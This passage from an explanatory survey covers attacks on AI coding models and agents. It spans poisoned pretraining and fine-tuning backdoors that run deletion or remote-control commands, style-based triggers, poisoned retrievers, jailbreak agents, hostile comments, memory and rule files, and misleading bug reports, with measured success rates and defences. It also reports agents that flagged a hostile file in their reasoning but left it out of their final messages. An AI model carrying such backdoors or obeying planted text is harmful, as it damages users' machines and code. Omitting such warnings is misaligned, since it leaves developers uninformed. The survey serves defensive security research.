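The attack became much weaker with less poison. This test used the rare string and a single run of the largest model at each dose. The command appeared at least once in 32 tries for 20.0% of prompts with 500,000 poison documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. The slightly higher rate at 2,500 is probably noise. Even that dose had some effect, since the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger. Still, the command rarely appeared, even though 2,500 documents is ten times what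 Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. The experiment also cannot show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as models grow, because all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text.

### Backdoored agents that someone else publishes

An attacker who republishes an altered open-weight model does not need the alteration to survive a developer's later training. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied this attacker by fine-tuning the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on records of an agent solving about 2,400 coding tasks. They mixed in altered records in which a keyword appears in the output of one of the agent's tools, such as a file search, and the agent responds with a harmful tool call. A tool call is a structured request that the software around the model, called the harness, carries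 out automatically.

The researchers used three payloads. One deletes the project's files, one makes the machine send the attacker every command it runs from then on, and one lets the attacker control the machine remotely. They counted an attack as successful only if the harness ran the call and the call had the intended effect. This test is stricter than the one in the pretraining study, which checked the model's answer for the command without running it.

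On tasks like those in the training data, the attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time at the two doses that the researchers studied most closely. When they hid the keyword in five popular open-source projects that the model had not trained on, success depended heavily on the dose. With one altered record for every two clean ones, it averaged 84.1% to 94.8%, depending on the model and payload. With one for every four, it fell to between 32.7% and 63.4%, and with one for every ten, or at lower doses, it was zero. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can use as many altered records as they like, but someone who slips a few into another developer's fine-tuning data could not expect the same result.

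Fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might discourage people from using them, so Syros and colleagues added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table shows the average score on two coding benchmarks and the success rate of the payload that leaks commands.

| Model and stage | SWE-bench Verified | TerminalBench-Lite | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
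| 4 billion, original | 42.9% | 31.0% | – |
| 4 billion, after fine-tuning | 38.1% | 24.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 35.6% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion, original | 54.3% | 40.9% | – |
| 9 billion, after fine-tuning | 47.4% | 35.8% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 47.3% | 36.5% | 83.8% |

The smaller model recovered most of the coding ability it had lost and beat the original on one benchmark. The larger one recovered little, although Syros and colleagues attribute much of its remaining loss to tasks that ran out of time. Reinforcement learning did not weaken the backdoor in either model. But this training lasted at most 22 steps and was meant to restore coding ability, so it does not show that longer training by a suspicious user would fail to remove the backdoor.

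Users have few clues that a model has a backdoor if it works well and almost never misfires. Only one of the twelve main combinations of model, payload and dose produced any false alarms, at an average rate of 5%. The model's written reasoning is more revealing, because in the altered records the agent noted the trigger before acting on it. When the researchers removed those notes, the attack's success rate on the five projects fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Someone who monitors the reasoning would therefore have a good chance of noticing this version of the attack, though Syros and colleagues expect that attackers could learn to hide it.

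The backdoor's success also depends on the harness in which the user runs the model. The researchers had trained the backdoor on records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the smaller model, it succeeded 97.0% of the time in Claude Code, 74.0% in the open-source harness Pi and 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers could also tie the backdoor to Claude Code by making it depend on a tool that only Claude Code offers. Without that tool, the attack never succeeded. A security test could therefore miss the backdoor entirely if it uses a different harness from the victim's.

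### Vulnerable code or a command that runs at once

The payload was vulnerable code in *Sleeper Agents* and the attacks on completion models, but it is a command in the two newer studies of agents. An attacker who plants vulnerable code has to wait for somebody to accept, merge and deploy it, and then has to find the running program and exploit the flaw. A reviewer, a test or a static analyser can stop the attack at several points. A command does its damage while the agent is still working, before there is a patch for anyone to review.

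The defences differ too. Checks on a patch do not examine the commands the agent ran while writing it. Hu and colleagues recommend controls on the agent's actions instead, such as limiting its permissions, screening commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. An agent that works in a temporary environment, as GitHub's does, has less to damage or steal. None of these measures stops vulnerable code, because the agent is supposed to send its patch out of that environment.

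Vulnerable code may also be harder to plant than a fixed command. The command in the pretraining study is nearly the same every time, so the model only has to memorise it and connect it with a trigger. A useful vulnerability has to fit the program that the agent is editing. Hu and colleagues name this as an open question, and the payloads in *Kerkoporta* were also fixed. The models in *Sleeper Agents* did adapt their vulnerable code to the task, but the researchers had trained them directly to do this. So there is good evidence that poisoned web text can make a small agent run a fixed command, and that a model can keep a habit of writing vulnerable code through safety training. The evidence does not yet show that an outsider could use web text to plant that habit in an agent.

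### Coding style as a trigger, and smaller doses

Other recent work returns to smaller models and studies how well an attacker can hide the poison. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) used coding style as the trigger. There are many ways to write a loop or add one to a number, and some are rare. Rewriting code in a rare style does not change what the program does, and it adds no dead code or strange names for a filter to find.

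The attack was tested on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and StarCoder, which have between 125 million and 3 billion parameters. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, CodeBERT gave the attacker's chosen output on 93.2% to 99.7% of triggered inputs across four tasks, which included detecting faults and repairing bugs. The attack works only if the style used as the trigger is rare in the clean examples. When 60% of them already used it, the success rate fell below 50%, because the model was also trained on the style paired with normal outputs.

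The table compares style triggers with two older kinds. The detector columns give the average share of poisoned examples that four automatic detectors found. Each range in the human reviewer column covers two groups of ten people. The last column shows how often a language model destroyed the trigger when the researchers asked it to rewrite the code in a standard style. The ranges in that column cover ten models.

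| Trigger | Detectors, CodeT5 | Detectors, StarCoder | Human reviewers | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 52.1% | 62.0% | 92–100% | 93–100% |
| Marked names | 64.4% | 53.8% | 50–67% | 78–99% |
| Rare style | 18.4% | 21.1% | 42–50% | 48–77% |

The reviewers knew they were looking for poisoned code, so people simply reading through a project would probably find less of it. The detectors also flagged 8.7% to 9.8% of clean examples when looking for style triggers, which would be a serious problem on a large training set.

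A developer could convert all the code to one style before training. In a test with a loop trigger, this cut the attack's success rate from 89.1% to 7.2%, but only because the style rule covered the feature used as the trigger. A rule that didn't affect the trigger made no difference, and one that happened to impose the trigger's own style raised the success rate to 99.2%. To guard against unknown triggers, the developer would have to standardise many features of the code.

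Attackers can also try to poison fewer training examples. The method in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that some examples are better than others for implanting a backdoor. It scores each candidate example by how much the trigger alone moves a model towards the attacker's output, then poisons the highest-scoring ones.

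On a bug-repair task with 46,680 training examples, they compared the scoring method with picking examples to poison at random. They counted only exact copies of the attacker's patch as successes. With 0.2% of the examples poisoned, or about 93, the attack succeeded 48.3% to 73.4% of the time with random selection and 61.3% to 87.7% with the scoring method, depending on the trigger. Results at this dose varied a lot from run to run. At 0.3%, random selection already reached 87.1% to 98.2%, which left little room for improvement. The attacked model was CodeBERT with an added component for writing code. The patch was always the same piece of code with an infinite loop, which would make a program hang but is very different from a vulnerability that fits the code around it.

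### Insecure code with no known attacker

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported behavior that looks like a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model wrote code with severe vulnerabilities for about 19% of ordinary requests. Mentioning a subject that is politically sensitive in China could raise that share by almost half. It reached 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, even though the location was irrelevant to the programming task.

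CrowdStrike had no evidence that anyone intended this and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have inadvertently taught it to associate such words with something negative, and that this association may have affected its code.

A sensitive word resembles a trigger, since it is a feature of the input that changes the model's behaviour, but the rest of the backdoor definition fits badly. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's formula requires a target operation *r*, which turns the correct output into the one the attacker wants. There is no *r* here, because the flaws vary and nobody is known to have chosen them. The behaviour is not hidden, because the model often writes vulnerable code without the sensitive words. It is also unreliable, since nearly three-quarters of the answers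 had no severe vulnerability even in the Tibet example.

The size of the effect does not show whether someone planted it. With 2,500 poison documents, Hu and colleagues' backdoor appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, a smaller difference than the eight percentage points in the Tibet example. It is still clearly a backdoor, because a clean model would not produce a command that contacts the attacker's server. Ordinary vulnerabilities contain no such evidence, so if a model writes somewhat worse code in certain contexts, outsiders may be unable to tell from the code alone whether someone planned it. The risk to the person who uses the code is the same either way, and a test that leaves out the real context of a request can miss it.

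### A search tool that fetches insecure examples

A backdoor can also be in the retriever, the part of some coding systems that searches a collection of code for examples that match the request. The system adds these examples to the prompt for the model that writes the code. The retriever is often a small model that developers download from a public site. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, studied an attacker who publishes a poisoned retriever and also gets a few vulnerable examples into the collection.

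Researchers trained a retriever so that a common word in the request, such as "file", made it favour code containing a particular unusual name. They added ten vulnerable examples with that name to a collection of about 22,000. Across nine pairs of words and names, at least one planted example appeared in the top ten results for 40.7% to 69.1% of requests that used the word. On other requests, the poisoned retriever ranked results slightly better than a clean one, so a routine quality check would not expose the attack.

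The researchers passed the top ten results to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and used a language model to judge the code they wrote. For requests with the chosen word, this judge found vulnerabilities in 29.5% to 42.8% of GPT-4o's answers and 23.8% to 42.2% of DeepSeek-R1's. With no attack, the rates were 17.6% for GPT-4o and 7.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

Those baselines probably make the attack look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues also tried an older attack, which brought a planted example into the top ten less than 1% of the time for requests with the word "get". The judge still found vulnerabilities in 24.5% to 26.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 20.2% to 22.0% of DeepSeek-R1's. The models almost never saw the planted examples, so those examples cannot explain the increase over the baselines. On the same word, the new attack's rates were only about 5 to 8 percentage points higher than the older attack's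 for GPT-4o, and about 10 to 13 points higher for DeepSeek-R1.

Of three detectors, spectral signatures found none of the planted examples. Activation clustering found 55% to 75% of them, but Li and colleagues did not measure how much clean code it also flagged, which affects how useful it is. The third, which looks for suspicious words, removed 55% to 70%, but only by accident. It flagged harmless words that it also flagged in a collection with no poison, and it never flagged the names the attacker had chosen.

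GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were unmodified in this experiment. The backdoor was in the search tool, and the flaws reached the models as text in their prompts.

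## Prompts and planted text that draw insecure code from an unmodified model

The backdoors described so far require someone to alter a model, or the search tool that feeds it, in advance. An attacker can also leave the model unmodified and look for inputs that already lead it to write insecure code. In Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's formula, the model *F* is then clean, and the attacker can choose only *T*, the change to its input.

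Researchers often call this work red-teaming, a term they use for three different situations. In the first, a user asks for harmful code, and researchers measure whether the model complies. In the second, a tester writes requests that look innocent and counts how often the answers contain a weakness. In the third, an honest user asks for ordinary code, but an outsider has planted text that the model reads along with the request. Only the third is an attack on the user, so a high success rate with hostile users does not mean that honest users face the same danger.

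### Users who ask for harmful code

Some coding agents run the code they write, so a harmful request can do damage immediately. RedCode, a 2024 benchmark, collects such requests. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used it to test an automatic attacker.

One part of the benchmark, RedCode-Exec, has 810 requests, 30 for each of 27 risks, such as deleting a sensitive file. Thirteen of the risks come from the CWE catalogue. Guo and colleagues ran each agent in an isolated environment and used scripts to check whether the damage named in the request had happened, so an unrelated flaw in the code did not count. Another part, RedCode-Gen, has 160 descriptions of functions that belong in malware, and a language model judged the resulting code.

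RedCodeAgent is an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It can use four published jailbreak methods, which alter a request to make a model less likely to refuse it, and a tool that suggests different code with the same effect. After each attempt, it receives the target's answer and the result of the check, and can revise the request and try again. It records the attacks that worked and looks up the three most relevant at the start of each new case, with a preference for short ones.

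The table shows how OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source agent, responded to the RedCode-Exec requests. The last column covers cases where the agent did not refuse but the damage did not happen.

| Method | Damage done | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 55.5% | 14.7% | 29.8% |
| GCG | 54.7% | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| AdvPrompter | 46.4% | 14.6% | 39.0% |
| AmpleGCG | 41.1% | 32.6% | 26.3% |
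| AutoDAN | 29.3% | 27.7% | 43.1% |
| RedCodeAgent | 72.5% | 7.5% | 20.0% |

All four jailbreak methods did worse than asking directly. Guo and colleagues explain that these methods aim to stop a model from refusing, whereas an attack on a coding agent also needs a program that works. AdvPrompter's results fit this explanation well, since it left the refusal rate almost unchanged but caused more of the agent's attempts to fail at what the original request asked for. AmpleGCG and AutoDAN also made refusals about twice as common.

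A jailbreak can help more when refusal is the main obstacle. OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90% of the plain malware requests, and GCG raised the success rate on them from 9.4% to 35.6%, although AutoDAN lowered it to 1.9%. An agent with a different design, ReAct, refused only 34.4% of the same requests, and GCG lowered its success rate from 65.6% to 59.4%.

RedCodeAgent can take 35 steps on each case, so comparing it with methods that get one attempt is somewhat unfair. When the researchers gave the older methods up to three rounds each, the best, GCG, reached 59.1% on RedCode-Exec. Extra attempts probably explain only part of the remaining gap, because 91.1% of RedCodeAgent's successes took no more than four steps. RedCodeAgent also raised the success rate on two commercial assistants, from 62.6% to 72.7% on Cursor and from 61.0% to 69.9% on Codeium.

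The plain requests already succeeded more than half the time on most of these agents, so there was often little refusal to overcome. The user in these tests knows what the code will do and wants it, so the results measure how far an agent obeys a hostile user. They are little guide to how often a programmer making an ordinary request would receive code with a hidden flaw.

### Testers who look for requests that lead to flaws

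Other researchers search for requests that bring out a model's existing weaknesses. CodeLMSec, a 2024 benchmark, was an early example. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024) write in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* that it automatically generates security-critical prompts and measures how often models answer them with insecure code. They class it as a study of ordinary use because it involves no attacker targeting a victim.

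*REDCODER* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to whole conversations. In the first stage, GPT-4o had up to five turns to get a version of Llama 3 with a safety filter to write insecure code. Amazon CodeGuru, a static analyser, checked the code, and GPT-4o used the result to plan its next conversation. Another model compared failed conversations with later successful ones on the same task and noted what had changed.

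After 20 attempts per task, this game produced 2,098 conversations. The researchers used them to train a smaller model to carry out the attack by itself. At each turn, this model looks up a tactic that worked after a similar exchange. It typically starts with harmless questions and adapts to the answers.

Mo and colleagues tested the attack on 170 tasks covering 43 types of weakness. Some tasks name the weakness that the code should contain, and others describe insecure behaviour in everyday words. The table compares the attack with giving the model the task directly and with two general jailbreak methods, GCG (which works on a single request) and ActorAttack (which spreads its request over several turns). Each figure is the share of attempts in which CodeGuru found a weakness.

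| Model | Direct request | GCG | ActorAttack | RedCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 9.4% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 39.4% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 23.5% | 1.8% | 12.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.7% | 33.1% | 8.2% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 9.4% | 22.5% | 8.8% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | – | – | 42.9% |

Mo and colleagues tried four existing methods on the four open models, and 14 of the 16 results were lower than for a direct request. Their explanation, similar to that of Guo and colleagues, is that the older methods look for an answer that begins by agreeing or that a language model judges harmful, and neither property makes the code contain a particular flaw.

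RedCoder's success rates depend on a generous criterion, which counts a conversation as a success if any reply contains any weakness in the CWE catalogue, even one unrelated to the task. Five replies also offer more chances for a flaw than one. The analyser that detects the weaknesses seems reasonably reliable. A doctoral student who read 20 of the conversations agreed with it on 18 and found weaknesses it had missed in the other two.

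The attack also worked on 20 types of weakness that its training had not covered, with a rate of 65.0% on the Qwen model. It was hard to stop with a filter that checked one exchange at a time, because no single message contained much evidence of the attack. The researchers trained another filter on conversations of this kind and had it check the whole conversation. This cut the rate from 61.2% to 25.0% for CodeGemma but only from 65.3% to 54.7% for Qwen.

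In these conversations, the attacker receives the insecure code. An honest user would get it only by happening to steer the model in a similar direction. The study therefore tests what models can be led to write more than what they write for ordinary users.

### Ordinary requirements that push security aside

A requirement that an honest user might pass on to a model is more worrying, because the user does not have to do anything unusual. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Usability as a Weapon*, studied requirements that make the insecure solution look more convenient.

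In one example, the task is to look up a student's record in an XML file. Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview solved the plain version safely by passing the student's name separately from the query, much like the bound parameter in the SQL example. When the prompt also required either partial matches or code simple enough for non-specialist auditors to follow, the model instead joined the name into the query, although both requirements can be met safely.

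Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pressure. Functionality pressure is a request for an added feature that a secure program could also provide. Implementation pressure is a request for qualities such as simplicity, speed or fewer dependencies. Trade-off pressure is a request that puts flexibility or compatibility ahead of security, such as letting certain users write parts of the query themselves.

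An automatic system finds these requirements, starting with a task that the target model already solves correctly and securely. A language model identifies what keeps the solution safe, a common insecure alternative, and the advantages of that alternative. It then writes new requirements that call for those advantages. Another model rejects requirements that openly ask for insecure code, and the system tries for up to three rounds.

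Each task fixes the type of weakness in advance, but not the exact insecure code. An attack succeeds if the new program still works but fails a security check that the original passed. The check can be one of the benchmark's tests or a hostile input that a language model wrote to tell the two programs apart. The study covers 75 tasks and 25 types of weakness. The table gives the Python results as shares of the tasks that each model solved securely at first.

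| Model | Solved securely at first | Functionality | Implementation | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat | 49 of 75 | 85.7% | 61.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 54 of 75 | 85.2% | 57.4% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 of 75 | 83.3% | 61.1% | 97.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 55 of 75 | 81.8% | 56.4% | 94.4% |

The trade-off results are the highest but the least surprising. The study defines these requirements as conflicting with the original security goal, so a model that meets them fully has to compromise that goal, even though a careful programmer might have objected or asked a question first. The other two columns are better evidence that a model can drop a safeguard when the requirements don't force it to.

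These success rates are high partly because the attacks were attempted repeatedly. With functionality pressure, the rate rose from 51.3% after the first attempt to 83.6% after the last. An attacker who tests requirements on the target model in advance can get the higher rate, but one who does not know which model a project uses may have to guess. The researchers tested whether successful requirements also worked on other models. Trade-off requirements written for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked at least 87% of the time on the others, while its implementation requirements worked only 5.0% to 15.8% of the time.

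The result for implementation pressure also depends heavily on the generated inputs. In 55.8% of the successes on the Gemini model, these inputs exposed a flaw that the benchmark's own security tests missed. The flaws tended to appear in unusual cases, which is a reason to test more thoroughly, but it also means the count depends on which tests a language model chose.

Li and colleagues imagine an outsider posting the requirement as a feature request, which would make this an attack through an issue. In their experiments, however, each model received a self-contained programming task, with no project to search and no existing code to change. The results therefore show how models respond to the wording of a request, and an agent working in a real project could respond differently.

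### A hidden comment in every completion request

An attacker targeting someone else's model needs a way to get text into its input. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) used a system's feedback feature, which stored answers that one user had corrected and showed them to the model as examples when another user made a similar request. Jenko and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker controls a plug-in in the victim's editor.

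Their attack, INSEC, targets completion models, which suggest code to insert at the cursor based on the code before and after it. The plug-in adds a short comment on the line above the cursor before it passes the request on, so the programmer receives a completion for the altered request instead of the original. The comment is the same in every request, so the plug-in doesn't have to work out which requests concern security.

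Jenko and colleagues measure the danger as

vulRate(*G*) = E[ **1**(*p* + *c* + *s* is vulnerable) ]

The indicator **1** equals 1 if the finished program has the chosen weakness and 0 otherwise. The average covers many completions of each task in a set of security-sensitive tasks. As with a backdoor, the attacker wants this rate to be high while the engine completes other code as correctly as before.

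The search for a comment needs only the engine's outputs. It starts with a pool of short candidates, some random and some derived from pairs of secure and insecure programs. In each round it replaces parts of the candidates at random, measures how often each one leads the engine to write code with the chosen weakness, and keeps the best. It chooses the final comment using a separate set of tasks. The search for one weakness on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct cost at most $5.80.

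The researchers ran separate attacks for 16 types of weakness in five programming languages. For each type they wrote 12 tasks and kept four for the final test. They took 100 completions of each task and used CodeQL to check for the one weakness the comment was meant to cause. In a manual check, CodeQL's verdicts were 98% accurate.

The attack raised the rate of vulnerable completions by around 50 percentage points on all the engines, including GitHub Copilot. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the rate rose from 22% to 73%. Comments optimised on two small open models still raised it to 55% and 59%, so an attacker can do much of the optimisation without contacting the victim's service. Copilot and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct completed ordinary code about as well as before, but weaker engines lost up to 22% of their score on programming tests.

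The evaluation used only four test tasks per weakness, and these engines are now old. The attack also requires a lot of access. A malicious plug-in can already run commands on the programmer's machine, so the attacker could steal files or plant a backdoor in the project more directly. INSEC is useful mainly to someone who wants the programmer to accept the flawed code and ship it in software that other people use.

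The comment does not have to look natural, because the plug-in works out of sight. Most of the optimised comments made little sense to a human reader and mixed words with code fragments, foreign characters and emojis. An attacker who hides text in a shared project has to make it look natural, because contributors may read it.

### Comments that state an insecure goal

In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) used readable, unoptimised comments. They wrote 700 unfinished web programs in Python, each with a comment that describes what the missing part should do in a way that calls for insecure code. Ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters completed these programs and, for comparison, 700 ordinary Python tasks.

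Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completions with an insecure comment contained a weakness, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% for the ordinary tasks. A completion counted if any of five detectors reported a weakness of at least medium severity, whether or not it was the one the comment called for. Without the detector that matches known patterns, the rates for the insecure comments fell to about 46% to 79%.

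The gap is hard to interpret because the ordinary tasks and the tasks with insecure comments are different programs. Most of the ordinary programs offer little opportunity for a vulnerability, while all the programs with insecure comments pass a visitor's input to a sensitive operation. Models might have made mistakes in many of those programs even with a neutral comment. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison combines the effect of the comment with the effect of the task.

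The other feature is the prompt, which tells the model to complete the parts that the comments mark, so the comments effectively become the user's instructions. In one example, the comment specifies a page that runs a system command named by the visitor, so code that followed it exactly would be insecure. A model can avoid the flaw only by refusing or by adding limits that nobody requested.

Munir and colleagues say that their results measure compliance, not end-to-end attack success. An end-to-end test would put the comment in a separate file from an outsider and pair it with a harmless request from the user. It would then have to check whether the file reaches the model, the model acts on the comment, and the user accepts the code. The study starts after the model has received the comment as an instruction.

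Within those limits, the results rule out instruction training as the reason models follow hostile comments. For three models, the researchers could compare versions from before and after this training. The later versions produced vulnerable code slightly less often, by 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points, so the tendency was already present after pretraining.

A comment's success probably depends on how openly it states its aim. Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) report in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* that direct instructions to write insecure code worked much better than hints, but they used older models and their tables give inconsistent figures. Munir and colleagues tested only plain statements. An attacker who wants a comment to survive review would have to be subtler, and might then have less success.

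### Project files that tell an agent how to work

Coding agents can take guidance from a text file that describes a project's conventions, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for several other agents. The agent loads this file at the start of every session. Some researchers call it a memory file and others a rule file. An outsider could change the file through an accepted pull request, or publish a ready-made one for others to download.

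Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested whether a memory file can make an agent leave out security checks. For each of 12 types of weakness, they prepared two files that present the relevant checks as poor engineering and never mention security. One file recommends leaving the checks out, and the other insists on it. A language model drafted the files, and the researchers revised them by hand.

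The researchers tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode with either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In each of 36 tasks, the agent had to fill in a missing part of a real C or C++ project. Each agent did every task once without a memory file and once with each version of the file. The researchers set the weakness in advance. They counted a program as secure if it compiled and could handle an input that had triggered the project's original flaw. They ran the developers' tests separately to see whether the program worked.

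The files had no clear effect. The share of secure programs changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and it rose in four of the six comparisons. In total, there were 204 pairs of programs written by the same agent for the same task, one with a hostile file and one without. The two programs differed in security in 30 pairs. The program written with the file was the insecure one in 15 of these and the secure one in the other 15, as one would expect if the differences came from chance.

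Santos de Moura and colleagues ran each task only once in each condition, and they estimate that a change of fewer than six tasks could be chance. Six of the 36 tasks is nearly 17 percentage points, so the files might still have a modest effect that the study was too small to detect. An effect as large as INSEC's would have been obvious. The conditions also favoured the attacker somewhat, since the hostile file was the only guidance in the project.

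The researchers also checked whether an agent tells the developer about the file. Claude Code named it in about two thirds of its final messages. In one case it explained that it had left out extra checks because of an instruction in the project's file, and it warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault.

Qwen's and DeepSeek's final messages rarely named the file, although their reasoning mentioned it far more often. DeepSeek's reasoning described the insistent version as an attack in a third of its sessions, but never described the milder one that way. Across both models, the reasoning described the file as an attack in 18 sessions, but the final message named the file in only four of them. A developer who reads only the final message would usually miss the warning. Claude Code records only a summary of its reasoning, so its reasoning figures can't be compared with those of the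 other two models.

Recognising the attack did not reliably lead to secure code. Of the 18 programs, three were insecure where the program written without the file had been secure, and two were the other way round. In one of the three, DeepSeek had identified the file in its reasoning as an attempt to get unsafe code and decided to ignore it. The flaw may have had nothing to do with the file, because the agents' results varied about as much in both directions throughout the study. For the same reason, a final message that names the file shows that the agent noticed it, but not that the file changed the code.

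### Rule files that swap in an attacker's package

A hostile file had a much larger effect in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The attacker publishes a package that offers the same functions as a popular one, such as NumPy, but also runs hidden code, and tries to make the agent import it instead. The payload is a single package name, fixed in advance, and does not correspond to any entry in the CWE catalogue. Apart from loading that package, the agent's program can be free of flaws.

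The attack, PackHallu, searches for wording to add to an otherwise normal rule file. A language model acts as a coding agent on sample tasks, and the search counts how often the fake package appears anywhere in its work, including its reasoning. This gives more feedback than checking only the finished code. The same model then suggests why a version failed and rewrites it. The search runs for 20 rounds and keeps the five best versions each round.

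Wang and colleagues tested the result on programming tasks that normally call for one of five popular packages, using the open-source agent OpenHands with five models. They measured how often the agent's code imported the fake package, and how often that code also ran and activated the package. Each rate covers only tasks that the agent had handled properly without the attack. The table shows averages over the five packages. TAP, an older method that also uses a language model to refine prompts, was the strongest alternative.

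| Model | TAP, imported | PackHallu, imported | PackHallu, imported and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.3% | 58.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 34.8% | 93.6% | 85.7% |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 47.9% | 68.5% | 63.4% |
| GLM4.7-Flash-30B | 75.7% | 84.0% | 74.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 32.8% | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| Average | 44.9% | 79.3% | 67.7% |

In these tests, the attacker had optimised the text on the same agent and model that the victim used. Wang and colleagues report that the attack also transfers well to other agents and models, and that existing detectors either miss most of the altered files or flag too many harmless ones. The researchers turned off the steps at which a person would normally confirm the agent's actions and hosted the fake packages on a private server, so they did not test whether a developer would notice an unfamiliar name or whether a public registry would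 remove the packages.

The two studies of project files differ in too many ways to show exactly why one attack worked and the other did not. Wang and colleagues used an automatic search to optimise their text, while Santos de Moura and colleagues had a language model draft theirs and then revised it by hand. The studies also used different agents, models and programming languages. The kind of payload may matter as much as these differences. A rule about which package to use looks like a normal project convention, and the agent can follow it the same way in every program. To leave out a security check, the agent has to work out where the check would go in unfamiliar code, and it may tend to write one anyway. The studies of backdoored agents likewise give stronger evidence for attacks whose payload is a fixed command than for those whose payload is vulnerable code that has to fit the program.

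## Bug reports that mislead a repair agent

Unlike a rule file, which sets how an agent works, an issue defines the agent's task. An attacker can therefore ask the agent to add a vulnerability to a project, provided the request looks like part of fixing a bug. Since 2025, four studies have tested how often agents comply.

### What the attacker can do

All four studies assume a black-box attacker who can only write the issue. The agent's patch then enters the project if it passes the tests or if a hurried reviewer approves it.

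The studies differ in how much the attacker can practise. Przymus and colleagues have the attacker write a report using the project's public code and a small model on an ordinary computer. In the SWExploit study, Chen and colleagues also let the attacker see the victim agent's patches and revise the issue up to ten times. Ten versions of one bug report would attract attention on a public tracker, so in practice this attacker would need to know which agent the project uses and run a private copy. For this reason, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) allow only one attempt in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*. Trad and colleagues have the attacker practise on a model other than the victim's.

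There may be no attacker. The project page for *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* points out that a well-meaning user could copy the same bad advice from a contaminated website into an issue. The agent would receive identical text either way.

### How closely people check agents' patches

Projects have become more likely to review agents' pull requests. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), more than half of these pull requests were merged without review early in the period it covers, but only about 12% were by February 2026. The rate for pull requests written by people stayed at around 14%. The share of repositories that merged every agent pull request they received without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Among projects that merge some changes without review, 25% of agents' bug fixes were merged that way. Agents' pull requests were also merged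 faster than people's in every month, possibly because they were simpler or because reviewers took less care.

A recorded review does not always involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) studied repositories that receive pull requests from both agents and people. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but only other agents had reviewed 57.63% of those. People therefore left a recorded review on about 30% of the agents' pull requests. They probably read more than that, because maintainers can read a patch without commenting on it.

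Projects also turn down many of these patches. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study in which 46.41% of agents' pull requests were rejected. It also notes that one research dataset alone holds 932,791 pull requests from agents, across 116,211 repositories. These figures don't separate out patches that agents wrote in response to a stranger's issue, so they cannot show how often the attack's last step would succeed.

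There seems to be no public record of a vulnerability that entered a real project because a bug report misled a repair agent. The nearest evidence comes from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), which catalogued text on GitHub that is hidden from people but addressed to AI agents. It found 43 attacks and 345 defensive messages, such as requests that agents identify themselves. Of the attacks, 44% were attempts to steal the agent's secrets, 37% to make it do some side job, and 19% to forge its verdict on something it was checking. One of the side jobs was a feature request that concealed a backdoor in the software itself. But a search for hidden text would miss most of the issues in the four studies, because their misleading parts are visible and look like ordinary technical detail.

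Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) showed that the attack can also work on a commercial product, GitHub's Copilot agent. Once a maintainer assigned the agent a malicious issue, it added a backdoor to a program. Przymus and colleagues write that real attackers have already used issue trackers against AI systems, but the news article they cite about crafted tickets describes a proof of concept.

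### Reports that ask for a security fix to be undone

The simplest misleading report describes no real bug. Przymus and colleagues wrote 51 such reports about five well-known Python projects, including Django and Flask, and gave them to SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4. They used private copies of the projects. Two security experts read each patch and judged whether it did what the attacker wanted.

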